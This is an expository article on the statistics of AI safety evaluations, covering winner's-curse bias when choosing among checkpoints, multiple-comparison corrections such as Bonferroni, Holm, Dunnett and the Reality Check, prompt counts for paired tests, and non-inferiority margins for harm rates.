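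The method behind these corrections is a bootstrap, which uses the benchmark's own tasks to imitate drawing a new test. Xu and colleagues include it in a reporting format called RULER. For SWE-bench Verified it works like this:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and keep every model's result on each task drawn.
2. Rank the models on this smaller test and take the winner.
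3. Subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the smaller test.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 500 tasks have smaller errors than scores on 268.

The third step treats scores on the full benchmark as the true scores, so the difference measures how much luck helped the winner of the smaller test. Keeping all the models' results on a task together preserves the correlation between models. The method is called an "m-out-of-N bootstrap" because it draws m tasks, here 268, from N.

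An ordinary bootstrap draws 500 tasks, as many as the full benchmark contains, while the m-out-of-N bootstrap draws fewer. Luck in the full benchmark's scores separates models that are really tied, and the ordinary bootstrap treats too much of that separation as real. Smaller draws have larger errors, so the leader among nearly tied models changes more often from one draw to the next. Xu and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew every model's true score. The winner's score was too high by 1.41 points on average. The ordinary bootstrap correction reduced this error to 0.46 points, and the m-out-of-N correction reduced it to 0.21.

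A version of the shrinkage correction left 1.10 points. It ignored the correlation between models and estimated the true differences from the whole leaderboard, where the wide gaps between strong and weak entries probably made the small gaps among the leaders look more reliable than they were. Shrinkage would work better on twenty checkpoints of similar quality.

Xu and colleagues also checked the correction on real results. They split each benchmark in half at random, ranked the models on one half and scored the chosen models on the other, 200 times per benchmark. The top model's score fell by an average of 2.38 points across the benchmarks. After they corrected the first-half scores, the average discrepancy was 0.73 points. Halving a test makes the bias about 1.4 times as large, so 2.38 points overstates the problem on the full benchmarks. On the 50-task LiveBench test, the score fell by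 7.8 points and the correction removed only 4.6 of them. The correction can also remove too much when the top model is far ahead.

A safety team could apply the same procedure to a table of its own verdicts, with a row for each prompt and a column for each checkpoint. It corrects only for choosing once among a fixed set of candidates. If the team then develops new candidates and chooses among them with the same prompts, the bias can build up from round to round.

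A noisy test can also rank the wrong model first. Using data modelled on a public leaderboard, *The Leaderboard Lottery* estimates that the top-ranked model is truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Xu and colleagues could not clearly separate the top 13 entries on SWE-bench Verified.

### When failures are rare

None of these leaderboards measures harm rates, which are often close to zero for a well-trained model. The normal formula is inaccurate near zero. With a true harm rate of 1% and 100 prompts, the standard error is 1 point, and the formula puts the best of 20 candidates at −0.9%. A measured harm rate cannot be below zero, so the bias cannot exceed the true harm rate. Viakhirev and colleagues saw the same effect at the top of the accuracy scale. For three groups of image and medical classifiers that were all more than 95% accurate, with eight test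 items each, a normal model predicted a bias of 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the actual bias was 2.1 to 2.4 points.

The error can be very large relative to the harm rate, however. Suppose that 20 candidates all have a true harm rate of 1% and that each is tested on its own 400 prompts. Each candidate will give 4 unsafe responses on average, but the one with the fewest will average less than 1. Its measured harm rate will be about 0.2%, a fifth of its true rate.

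With only 100 prompts, the winner will almost certainly have a perfect score. Each candidate has a 37% chance of giving no unsafe response, so the chance that all 20 give at least one is 0.63²⁰, about 1 in 10,000. On average, about seven candidates will have perfect scores, and the test can't be used to choose among them. These figures can change a good deal if the candidates all get the same prompts. If every candidate fails on exactly the same prompts, all 20 have perfect scores 37% of the time, and otherwise none do.

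The rule of three, which gives an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate after 100 prompts with no failures, is also valid only for a checkpoint chosen in advance. If 20 independent candidates all have a true failure rate of 3%, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. To keep the risk of error at 5% after picking the best of the 20, the team would have to raise the upper limit to 5.8%.

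## Testing the best candidate against the baseline

If a team tests 20 candidates that are all as safe as the baseline, at least one will almost always score higher than the baseline, because the baseline has only a 1 in 21 chance of getting the best score. A significance test instead requires a lead that luck would rarely produce, and that lead must be larger the more candidates the team tried.

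### One candidate named in advance

Suppose first that the team picks one checkpoint before any testing. The checkpoint and the baseline each give one response to the same 400 prompts, with these results:

| | Candidate safe | Candidate unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline safe | 350 | 10 |
| Baseline unsafe | 22 | 18 |

On 400 prompts, the baseline gives 40 unsafe responses and the candidate gives 28, so their measured harm rates are 10% and 7%. Only the candidate responds safely on 22 prompts, and only the baseline does on 10. These 32 prompts, on which the two models get different verdicts, are called discordant pairs. The measured gain is (22 − 10)/400, or 3 percentage points. The other 368 prompts don't affect the gain because they add equally to both models' totals.

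The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for data of this kind in 1947. If the two models are equally safe, a discordant pair is as likely to be a fix as a new failure. The exact version of the test therefore treats the discordant pairs as tosses of a fair coin, as *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains. The one-sided p-value is the chance of at least 22 heads in 32 tosses. Write C(32, k) for the number of ways to get exactly k heads. Then

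p = [C(32, 22) + C(32, 23) + … + C(32, 32)] / 2³² = 0.025.

The p-value is below 5%, so the candidate passes. The test is one-sided because the gate checks only for improvement. A two-sided test would also count equally lopsided results in the baseline's favour, which would double the p-value to 0.0501, so the candidate would narrowly fail. The team has to decide which version to use before it sees the results.

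Using the same prompts for both models makes the test more sensitive. If each model had its own 400 prompts and the harm rates were still 10% and 7%, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.06, because one model might have had easier prompts.

The coin-toss calculation assumes that the discordant pairs are independent, so prompts that come in families can make the p-value too small.

The exact test is also stricter than its nominal 5% level, because the number of fixes must be a whole number. With 32 discordant pairs, 21 fixes give a p-value of 0.055 and 22 give 0.025, so an equally safe candidate passes only 2.5% of the time. With 30 discordant pairs, a candidate needs 20 fixes to pass, and an equally safe one passes 4.9% of the time. Averaged over the numbers of discordant pairs that are likely in this example, an equally safe candidate passes a little under 4% of the time.

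### The same result as the best of 20

Now suppose the team chose the candidate with 22 fixes and 10 new failures after seeing that it had the best result of the 20. Even if the team tests only this candidate, the risk of a false certification is higher than the 5% that a single test normally carries. The winner usually has the smallest p-value of the 20, so it passes in nearly every case where any of them would have. The risk is therefore close to the familywise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false certification if all 20 were tested.

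If the tests are independent and no candidate has a real gain, each has a 95% chance of failing the gate. All 20 fail with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so

familywise error rate = 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The exact McNemar test would bring this down to a little over 50%, because its error rate per candidate is below 5%.

The tests are not independent, though, because every candidate's gain is measured against the same baseline score. If B is the error in the baseline's measured harm rate and Cᵢ is the error in candidate i's, a candidate with no true gain has a measured gain of B − Cᵢ. If all these errors are independent and have variance σ², each gain has variance 2σ². Any two gains share only B, so their covariance is σ² and their correlation is σ²/(2σ²), or 0.5. *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials* (Choodari-Oskooei, Bratton and colleagues, 2020) gives the same figure for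 medical trials in which several treatments share a control group of equal size.

The 20 comparisons remain correlated even when all the models answer the same prompts, because chance variation in the baseline's sampled responses, or in the judge's verdicts on them, affects every comparison.

To work out the familywise error rate, treat the errors as draws from a bell curve. A candidate passes at the 5% level if its gain exceeds 1.645 standard errors. The standard error of the gain is √2 × σ, so the gain must exceed 2.33σ. If the baseline's error is b times σ, a candidate passes when its own luck supplies the remaining 2.33 − b. Once b is fixed, the candidates' errors are independent again, so all 20 fail with probability Φ(2.33 − b)²⁰, where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. Averaging over the baseline's possible luck gives

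familywise error rate = 1 − average of Φ(2.33 − b)²⁰ = 34%.

The chance that at least one candidate passes varies widely around the average, depending on the error in the baseline's score. It is 18% if the baseline's score equals its true harm rate, 86% if the score is one standard error worse, and about 1% if it is one standard error better. If teams share a baseline run that happened to score badly, most of their searches can look successful.

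On average, one of the 20 candidates passes by luck (20 × 5% = 1), whether or not the tests share a baseline. With a shared baseline, these false certifications are more likely to occur together. When there are any, there are about three on average, compared with 1.6 for independent tests. *The use of complex clinical trials*, a review of trials that test several treatments at once, reports that a common control group makes one or more false positives less likely and two or more more likely. The second part holds for a few treatments but not for 20 candidates tested at the 5% level, where sharing a baseline lowers the chance of two or more false certifications from 26% to about 20%, but raises the chance of five or more from 0.3% to about 6.5%. So when several candidates all beat the baseline, their results only weakly confirm one another.

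The team can reduce the shared error by running the baseline several times. If all the remaining error comes from random decoding, four baseline responses to each prompt instead of one would cut the standard error of every candidate's gain by about 21% and lower the correlation between gains to 0.2. The team would need 24 responses per prompt instead of 21, or 14% more. The baseline's result on each prompt would be an average of four verdicts, so the team would have to replace the McNemar test with one that accepts fractions. These calculations assume that the team did not choose the baseline because of a lucky score.

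### Bonferroni and Holm

Wason, Stecher and Mander (2014), in *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials*, report that statisticians disagree about whether several comparisons with one control require a correction, although some drug regulators require one. Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues give the example of STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial that limited the error rate for each treatment separately because each treatment was a distinct question. If researchers had tested the treatments in separate trials, nobody would have asked for a correction. This argument is weaker for a team that will release one of 20 interchangeable checkpoints, because the team is asking one question, whether the best checkpoint is safer than the baseline, and has 20 chances to get a positive result.

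The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. For 20 candidates, the threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the familywise error rate is at most 20 × 0.0025, or 5%, however the candidates' scores are related.

The candidate with 22 fixes and 10 new failures has a p-value of 0.025, ten times the threshold, so it does not pass the test. Among 20 independent candidates with no real gains, at least one would have a p-value this small about 40% of the time. With 32 discordant pairs, a candidate needs at least 25 fixes to pass, which is a measured gain of at least 4.5 points, compared with 3 for this candidate.

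The correction must count every candidate that could have won. If the team tested 20 checkpoints, discarded 15 for their poor scores and applied a threshold of 0.05/5 to the rest, the familywise error rate would be well above 5%. The team need not count candidates it discarded for reasons unrelated to these scores, such as cost. It can also choose the winner on one set of prompts and test only that candidate on a fresh set, at the full 5% threshold.

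Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, introduced a procedure that can certify more candidates than Bonferroni at the same familywise error rate. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 0.05/19, the third with 0.05/18, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that fails and certifies the candidates before it. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.0026 and 0.02, the team certifies one candidate with Bonferroni and two with Holm, because 0.0026 is just below 0.05/19. Like Bonferroni, Holm's procedure controls the error rate however the scores are related. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call it uniformly better than Bonferroni. But a team that wants to certify only the winner gains nothing from it, because its first step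 is the Bonferroni test.

Another approach is to choose one comparison in advance and treat the rest as leads for further work. *FutureBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models handle false information in a supplied text, names a single McNemar test as primary and labels its other comparisons exploratory. Under this approach, a candidate with an impressive exploratory result would need another test before a safety team called it safer than the baseline.

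### Dunnett's test for a shared baseline

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the candidates share a baseline. With a correlation of 0.5, the threshold of 0.0025 gives a familywise error rate of about 3.3% instead of the permitted 5%. *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control* (Dunnett, 1955) presents a test for this situation. The test uses the same calculation that produced the 34% figure, but raises the cut-off until the familywise error rate is 5%. For 20 candidates, the cut-off rises from 1.645 standard errors to about 2.65, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004.

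Dunnett's threshold is only slightly more lenient than Bonferroni's. A candidate with 24 fixes and 8 new failures has a p-value of 0.0035, which passes under Dunnett's threshold but fails under Bonferroni's. The two thresholds are closer when there are fewer comparisons. *Many-to-one comparisons after safety selection in multi-arm clinical trials* uses a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. At that rate, Dunnett's threshold is 0.0135 for two treatments and 0.0094 for three, compared with 0.0125 and 0.0083 for Bonferroni's.

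Dunnett's test depends on using the right correlation between the candidates' gains. If the team runs the baseline many times, the gains become nearly independent, and a threshold of 0.004 gives a familywise error rate of almost 8%. If the candidates are checkpoints from one training run and tend to make the same mistakes, their gains may have a correlation well above 0.5, and the threshold is stricter than necessary. The test also relies on the bell curve, which fits poorly when few verdicts differ.

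Dunnett's test can be combined with Holm's step-by-step method. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) proves that many tests of this kind can be applied in steps without raising the familywise error rate. The steps help only with candidates after the first.

The table shows what each rule requires of the winner and how often a candidate with a true gain of 3 points would pass. It assumes 400 prompts, different verdicts on 8% of them, and errors that follow a bell curve.

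| Rule | Threshold for the winner's p-value | Assumption about the candidates' scores | Chance of passing with a true gain of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | The team named one candidate in advance | 69% |
| Dunnett | About 0.004 | Gains have a correlation of 0.5 | 30% |
| Bonferroni | 0.0025 | None | 25% |
| Holm | 0.0025 for the first candidate, then higher | None | 25% or slightly more |

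So on this benchmark, a test that keeps false certifications at 5% for 20 candidates will reject most candidates with a real gain of 3 points. The measured gains of those that pass will tend to be inflated.

### Estimating the correlation from the verdicts

A team rarely knows how strongly its candidates' scores are correlated, but it can use its own table of verdicts to account for the correlation. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, proposed a test of whether the best of many forecasting models beats a benchmark. For safety scores, the table has a row for each prompt and a column for each candidate. Each entry is 1 for a fix, −1 for a new failure and 0 if the candidate and the baseline got the same verdict. A column's average is that candidate's measured gain. The test then has five steps:

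1. Record the largest measured gain among all the candidates.
2. Draw 400 rows at random, allowing repeats, and keep each row whole.
3. Compute every candidate's gain on the drawn rows and subtract its gain on the original table.
4. Record the largest of these differences.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repeats in which the largest difference is at least as large as the gain from step 1.

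The subtraction in step 3 simulates the case where every candidate's true gain is zero, so the differences show how large a gain the luckiest candidate would show. As in the leaderboard bootstrap, drawing whole rows preserves the correlation between candidates, which here includes the correlation from sharing a baseline. If the prompts come in families, the team should draw whole families instead of single rows. White's data were daily prices, so he drew runs of consecutive days.

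The correction can be large. White compared 3,654 simple models for predicting the daily direction of the American stock market over 758 trading days. The best model was right 54.7% of the time and the benchmark 50.8%. The best model had a p-value of 0.0036 when tested as though it were the only one, but 0.204 under the Reality Check. Bonferroni would have been useless here, since 3,654 × 0.0036 is about 13, which exceeds 1. The Reality Check gave a much smaller value because many of the models made similar forecasts, and White found that adding more such models raised the p-value only gradually.

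Adding many bad checkpoints makes it harder for a good one to pass, because step 3 treats a candidate that is clearly worse than the baseline as though it were equally safe. The economist Peter Hansen later changed the test so that a candidate whose measured gain is far enough below zero keeps its poor average in the resampling and therefore rarely has the largest difference. With 400 prompts, the cutoff is about 1.9 standard errors below zero.

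Hansen also divides each gain by its own standard error. Candidates that differ from the baseline on many prompts have the noisiest gains, and without this division they would mostly determine the maximum. For example, a candidate with 32 fixes and 19 new failures has a larger measured gain than one with 22 fixes and 10 new failures, but its p-value is nearly 0.05, compared with 0.025 for the other. Dividing by the standard error ranks the candidate with 22 fixes higher.

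Both versions need the verdict for every candidate on every prompt, including those candidates the team has abandoned. They are also approximations that improve with more data, whereas Bonferroni with exact p-values guarantees its error rate at any sample size.

### How many prompts a paired test needs

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of prompts in a paired comparison. If d is the share of prompts on which the verdicts differ and g is the true gain, then for a one-sided gate

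number of prompts = (z₁ + z₂)² × (d − g²)/g².

Here z₁ is the cut-off in standard errors, and z₂ depends on the desired power. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. The next table assumes that the verdicts differ on 8% of prompts.

| True gain | One candidate named in advance | One of 20, Dunnett | One of 20, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 540 | 1,070 | 1,170 |
| 2 points | 1,230 | 2,420 | 2,650 |
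| 1 point | 4,940 | 9,710 | 10,640 |

Correcting for 20 candidates roughly doubles the number of prompts needed, while halving the gain to be detected roughly quadruples it. For a team looking for small improvements, the size of the gain therefore matters more than the number of candidates. Correcting for only a few comparisons requires a smaller increase. In the trial design examined in *Designs for adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial*, correcting for two treatments instead of one increased each group from 234 patients to 274.

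The number of prompts needed also depends on how often the two models' verdicts differ. Kotawala calculated how many questions it would take to distinguish neighbouring models among the top ten on the capability exam MMLU-Pro, using a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. The top two were 1.18 points apart, and distinguishing them required 1,697 questions. The fifth and sixth were 1.88 points apart but required 5,787, because they disagreed on 3,134 of the 12,032 questions, while the top two disagreed on only 364. For a given gain, a checkpoint therefore needs fewer test prompts if its verdicts rarely differ from the baseline's.

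Many published comparisons are too small by this measure. Kotawala examined 40 pairs of small open models on four capability tests and found that 11 pairs needed more questions than the test contained. These included every pair whose scores were within 2 points of each other and no pair more than 5 points apart. Correcting for all 40 comparisons multiplied the required number of questions by 2.11, which raised the number of pairs without enough questions to 14. To check the formula, Kotawala drew samples of the recommended size from three of the pairs, and the significance test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples.

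The same 40 comparisons would typically have needed 2.15 times as many questions if they had been unpaired, with each model answering its own set. Popular sample-size calculators can mislead here because several report the size for unpaired tests. For example, Kotawala considers two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% whose results have a correlation of 0.3. The correct number is 1,028 questions, but adjusting a standard calculator's answer in the obvious way gives 515.

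Clusters of related questions can greatly increase the number of questions needed. The fourth and fifth models on MMLU-Pro were 6.6 points apart, and detecting that gap took only 433 questions if the questions were independent. But much of the gap came from particular subjects, and treating each subject as a cluster raised the number to 13,621. A safety benchmark could have the same problem if a candidate improves on one category of harm and the team wants to make a claim about harmful requests in general. A team also needs a stricter test if it repeatedly checks results as they arrive and stops when they look good.

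Kotawala's formula treats harm rates like any other rate, so it also applies to safety tests, but the numbers do not carry over. Two well-trained models may both refuse nearly every prompt, which leaves few discordant pairs (prompts on which the models' results differ).

### When few verdicts differ

Many calculations approximate the coin tosses with a bell curve. They divide the difference between fixes and new failures by the square root of their total, then look up the p-value. For 22 fixes and 10 new failures, this gives 12/√32 = 2.12 and a one-sided p-value of 0.017, compared with the exact 0.025. The p-values differ because the bell curve is smooth while the number of fixes changes in whole steps, and each step matters more when there are few discordant pairs.

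*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives a medical example with eight discordant pairs, seven in one direction and one in the other. The two-sided p-value is 0.034 with the bell curve and 0.070 with the exact test, so the result is significant at the 0.05 level only by the first method. The methods can disagree near that threshold even in large samples. On HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, Kotawala found that the discordant pairs for two models split 295 to 249, with p-values of 0.049 (bell curve) and 0.054 (exact test).

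Fagerland and colleagues nevertheless advise against the exact test. They calculated error rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size and true rates, with up to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test's error rate averaged 2.0%, which reduces its power. The bell-curve version's error rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the combinations, but was never higher than 5.4%. They recommend a compromise, the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Its error rate never exceeded 5% in their calculations. For 22 fixes and 10 new failures, the one-sided mid-p-value is 0.018. They also advise against the "continuity correction", a common adjustment to the bell-curve version that makes it about as strict as the exact test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), for instance, still uses this correction.

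Their advice suits a single candidate named in advance, but they studied only the 5% level. A correction for 20 candidates uses a much smaller threshold, far out in the tail of the distribution, where the approximations are less accurate. Suppose a candidate has eight fixes and no new failures. The bell curve gives a p-value of 0.0023 and the mid-p test gives 0.0020, both below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. The exact test gives 1/256, or 0.0039, the probability that a fair coin lands heads eight times in a row, so the candidate does not pass. The exact test is safer when the threshold is this low and a false certification would do serious harm.

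Resampling does not solve the problem either. If a candidate had no new failures in the original test, no resample will contain any, so the Reality Check will understate how much the candidate's gain could vary.

With very few discordant pairs, even a perfect candidate cannot pass. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/2 raised to the number of discordant pairs, so a test at the 5% level needs at least five, and a Bonferroni-corrected test for 20 candidates needs at least nine. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) gives no p-value for comparisons with fewer than five discordant pairs. Its tests are two-sided, so even five pairs could not reach significance at 5%.

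This limit matters for safety tests because good baselines rarely fail. A baseline with a harm rate of 1% gives about four unsafe responses to 400 prompts. A candidate that never fails can have only four fixes, which gives a p-value of 1/16, or about 0.06. To expect the nine fixes that a Bonferroni gate requires, the team would need about 900 prompts and a candidate that never failed.

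## What passing or failing the test shows

The 5% in a significance gate is the share of candidates exactly as safe as the baseline that pass. A release committee usually wants to know how many of the passing candidates are no safer than the baseline. That depends on how many of the tested candidates were safer than the baseline.

### How many certificates are wrong

Suppose that over several years a developer tests 100 candidates and names each one before its test, so that selection plays no part. Ten are truly safer than the baseline and 90 are exactly as safe. If the gate has 50% power, 5 of the 10 safer candidates pass. So do 5% of the other 90, or 4.5 on average. Of the 9.5 certificates, 4.5 are false, which is 47%. In general, if a share s of the candidates is truly safer,

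share of certificates that are false = (1 − s) × error rate / [(1 − s) × error rate + s × power].

If half of the candidates are truly safer than the baseline, 9% of the certificates are false, but if only 1 in 100 is safer, 91% are false. Both figures assume that the other candidates are exactly as safe as the baseline. They would be lower if some were less safe, because those candidates pass less than 5% of the time.

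Adding prompts raises the power but does not change the number of false certificates. With 90% power, the developer would certify 9 safer candidates and still 4.5 equal ones, so a third of the certificates would be false. Without more prompts, a stricter threshold of 0.0025 (the Bonferroni threshold for 20 candidates) would lower that share to about 16%, but the gate would pass only about one of the ten safer candidates instead of five.

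The team can't measure s directly, so it has to judge it from experience. A checkpoint trained to fix a known weakness is more likely to have improved on the baseline than one that differs only in its random seed, and the same p-value is stronger evidence of improvement in the first checkpoint.

### Why the gains that pass are too large

A candidate that passes the test can be truly better than the baseline and still have a measured gain that is too large. Suppose that the candidate and the baseline each have a standard error of 1.5 points on 400 prompts and that their errors are independent. The measured gain then has a standard error of √2 × 1.5, or 2.12 points, and must exceed 1.645 × 2.12 = 3.5 points to pass. If the candidate's true gain is 2 points, every passing result overstates it by at least 1.5 points.

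To find the average exaggeration, let g be the true gain and a the amount of luck the candidate needs, in standard errors. Here a = 1.645 − 2/2.12 = 0.70. Then

average gain among passes = g + standard error × φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a)) = 2 + 2.12 × 0.312/0.241 = 4.7 points,

where φ(a) is the height of the bell curve at a and 1 − Φ(a) is the share beyond it, which is also the power. The candidate passes 24% of the time, and when it does, its gain looks more than twice as large as it is. When it fails, it shows a gain of 1.1 points on average. All the results together average 2 points, so the test itself is unbiased. The bias comes from looking only at the passes, and it arises even if the team has a single candidate.

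The table shows what happens to this candidate under stricter thresholds and with a longer test.

| Threshold for the p-value | Chance of passing, 400 prompts | Average gain if it passes | Chance of passing, 1,600 prompts | Average gain if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 24% | 4.7 points | 60% | 2.7 points |
| 0.004 (Dunnett, 20 candidates) | 4% | 6.5 points | 22% | 3.4 points |
| 0.0025 (Bonferroni, 20 candidates) | 3% | 6.8 points | 18% | 3.6 points |

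The corrections that keep false certifications rare therefore make the exaggeration worse. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that for unbiased estimates whose errors follow a bell curve, the exaggeration always grows as the threshold gets stricter or the power falls. They cite genetics, where heavy corrections for multiple comparisons have inflated the reported effects, and warn that proposals to lower the usual 5% threshold could do the same.

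They also proved that when power is below about 50%, fewer than 95% of the 95% confidence intervals around significant results contain the true value. In the example with 400 prompts, the interval contains the true gain of 2 points in 90% of cases where the candidate passes at the 5% threshold, but in only 20% of cases where it passes at the Bonferroni threshold.

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) named two ways a significant result can mislead. It can have the wrong sign, which is a Type S error, or exaggerate the size of the effect, which is a Type M error. They calculate that at 80% power, significant results exaggerate the effect by 12% on average and almost never have the wrong sign. The exaggeration becomes serious below 50% power, and wrong signs become common below 10%.

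Their main example is a 2007 study of 2,972 people, which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child (p = 0.015). But other research on sex ratios suggests that any real difference is well under 1 point, and the study's standard error was 3.3 points. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from such a study would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the difference eightfold on average.

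A safety gate that tests only for improvement can make a Type S error by certifying a candidate that is worse than the baseline. Suppose that half of a team's candidates are 1 point safer than the baseline and half are 1 point less safe. On 400 prompts, 12% of the safer candidates and 1.7% of the less safe ones pass, so about one in eight of the candidates that pass is less safe than the model it replaces.

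Low power is also a problem in clinical trials. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that a trial of median power that reaches significance overstates its effect by a factor of 2.9. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for the safety tests that AI developers run internally. Those tests could have higher power, since adding a prompt costs much less than enrolling a patient.

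The exaggeration can also make the next test too small. A team that measured a gain of 4.7 points might plan a repeat on new prompts and calculate that about 500 prompts give 80% power. If the true gain is 2 points, the power is only 28%, and the repeat will probably fail even though the candidate is safer. Reaching 80% power would take about 2,780 prompts. Gelman and Carlin therefore recommend planning with an effect size from outside the study, such as the gains that earlier candidates kept when retested.

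*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* disputes that these two measures are useful for designing studies or interpreting results. It favors testing against a minimum effect instead of zero, and reporting either the smallest estimate that could have been significant or an estimate corrected for bias. In the example, the smallest passing gain is 3.5 points, so a reader who knows this can see that a reported gain of 4 points only just passed. Testing against a minimum effect helps screen out trivial improvements. But if the team had to show a gain of more than 1 point, the candidate would have to score about 4.5 points better than the baseline, and the measured gains of those that passed would be further inflated, so the team would still need a corrected estimate.

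Van Zwet and Cator's remedy is shrinkage, the same correction that applies to a winner's lead. If true gains typically vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the shrinkage factor is 4/(4 + 4.5), or 0.47, and a measured gain of 4.7 points shrinks to 2.2, whether or not it was significant. The result depends heavily on the assumed spread. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the same gain would shrink to less than 1 point.

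### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Developers often report a failed significance test as a sign that two models are about equally safe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* states that GPT-5.6 Sol "performs comparably" to the previous production model on every category of disallowed content except gore and sexual content, and defines the phrase as no statistically significant difference. OpenAI likewise described GPT-5.5 as on par with GPT-5.4-Thinking, noting that the regressions in most categories were not significant.

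How much this means depends on how many prompts the test has. The scores for extremism in the August document are 0.906, 0.925 and 0.943, which match 48, 49 and 50 safe responses out of 53. If the category does have 53 prompts, a new model could give five unsafe responses where its predecessor gave none, a harm rate of 9.4% against zero, and a two-sided McNemar test would still find no significant difference (p = 0.06).

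The running example has more prompts, but the problem remains. If the candidate and the baseline both score exactly 10% on 400 prompts, the measured difference is zero and its standard error is 2.12 points. At the usual 95% confidence level, the candidate could still be up to 1.645 × 2.12 = 3.5 points worse. With a harm rate of 13.5%, it would give about a third more unsafe responses than the baseline.

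*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) measured how often comparisons on capability benchmarks are inconclusive. Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run and often say that the compressed version is practically as good as the original. Singh examined 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Among older versions made by volunteers, 69% of the comparisons neither showed a significant difference nor established that the two accuracies were within 2 points of each other. Among newer versions from one company, 78% did neither. The newer versions were closer to their originals, which made a difference harder to detect, but most of the tests were still too short to establish that the accuracies were within 2 points.

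Models with equal scores can also behave differently. In 145 of Singh's comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. A safety team could see the same harm rate before and after an update because the update fixed 20 failures and introduced 20 others. If the old failures involved rude language and the new ones involve weapons, the models are not equally safe.

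### Non-inferiority tests

The null hypothesis of a non-inferiority test is that the candidate is worse than the baseline by at least a stated margin, and the team needs enough evidence to reject this. A short or noisy benchmark makes that harder, whereas in an ordinary significance test for a difference it makes the candidate more likely to look equal to the baseline.

With a margin of 2 points, the test has three steps:

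1. Subtract the baseline's measured harm rate from the candidate's.
2. Add 1.645 standard errors of that difference, which gives the largest increase in harm that is still plausible at the 95% level.
3. Accept the candidate only if the result is below 2 points.

If the candidate and the baseline score equally on 400 prompts, the candidate could still be up to 3.5 points worse, so it fails a test that requires showing it is not 2 points worse. To pass, it would have to score at least 1.5 points better than the baseline. With about 1,220 prompts, an equal score is just enough to pass. But a candidate that is truly as safe as the baseline scores better only about half the time, so a team that wants an 80% chance of passing needs more prompts.

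| Margin | Prompts needed if the scores are equal | Prompts for an 80% chance of passing | The same, if verdicts differ on 8% of shared prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 540 | 1,240 | 550 |
| 2 points | 1,220 | 2,780 | 1,240 |
| 1 point | 4,870 | 11,130 | 4,950 |

The last column assumes that both models answer the same prompts and that the candidate is truly as safe as the baseline. Ruling out a loss of 2 points takes about as many prompts as detecting a gain of 2 points, because in both cases the true difference is 2 points from the value the team has to reject.

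An equivalence test is stricter than a non-inferiority test because it must also show that the candidate is not better by more than the margin. This matters for a claim that compression changed nothing, but a safety team has no reason to reject a candidate for being too safe. Singh's formula is meant to give the number of questions an equivalence test needs for 80% power. That number gives 80% power for the one-sided non-inferiority test, but only about 60% for a two-sided equivalence test on equally good models. A team would need nearly 40% more questions to reach 80% on the equivalence test.

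The team has to choose the margin before it sees the results, because otherwise it can pick one that the data happen to satisfy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of changes in AI judges, calculates the smallest margin that each of its results would pass, but treats these figures only as limits on how large an effect could be. One limit was so wide that the study calls the result inconclusive. Singh audited 16 published equivalence claims, and none had a numerical margin stated in advance.

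The margin is how much extra harm the developer will accept, so it can't be determined by statistics. Two percentage points may be tolerable on a difficult test where the baseline fails 10% of the time, but if the baseline fails 1% of the time, the same margin would allow the harm rate to triple. Half a point would be more sensible in that case, and the test would need about 4,900 prompts to give an 80% chance of passing if the two models' errors are independent.

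A candidate can be significantly worse than the baseline and still pass. Suppose that on 7,200 prompts its harm rate is 1 percentage point higher, with a standard error of 0.5. The increase is two standard errors, so it is significant, but the largest plausible increase is 1.8 points, which is within the allowed margin of 2 points. Anyone who reports the pass should also report the measured increase.

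#### The best of 20 unsafe checkpoints

Selection can make an inferior candidate look equal. Suppose that all 20 checkpoints have a true harm rate of 12.8%, almost 3 points worse than the baseline. On 400 prompts each, with independent errors, the standard error is 1.67 points and the best of the 20 should score about

12.8 − 1.87 × 1.67 = 9.7%.

The winner would score slightly below the baseline's 10%, and the test would find no significant difference. The team might conclude that the winner is at least as safe as the old model, when it would give 28% more unsafe responses.

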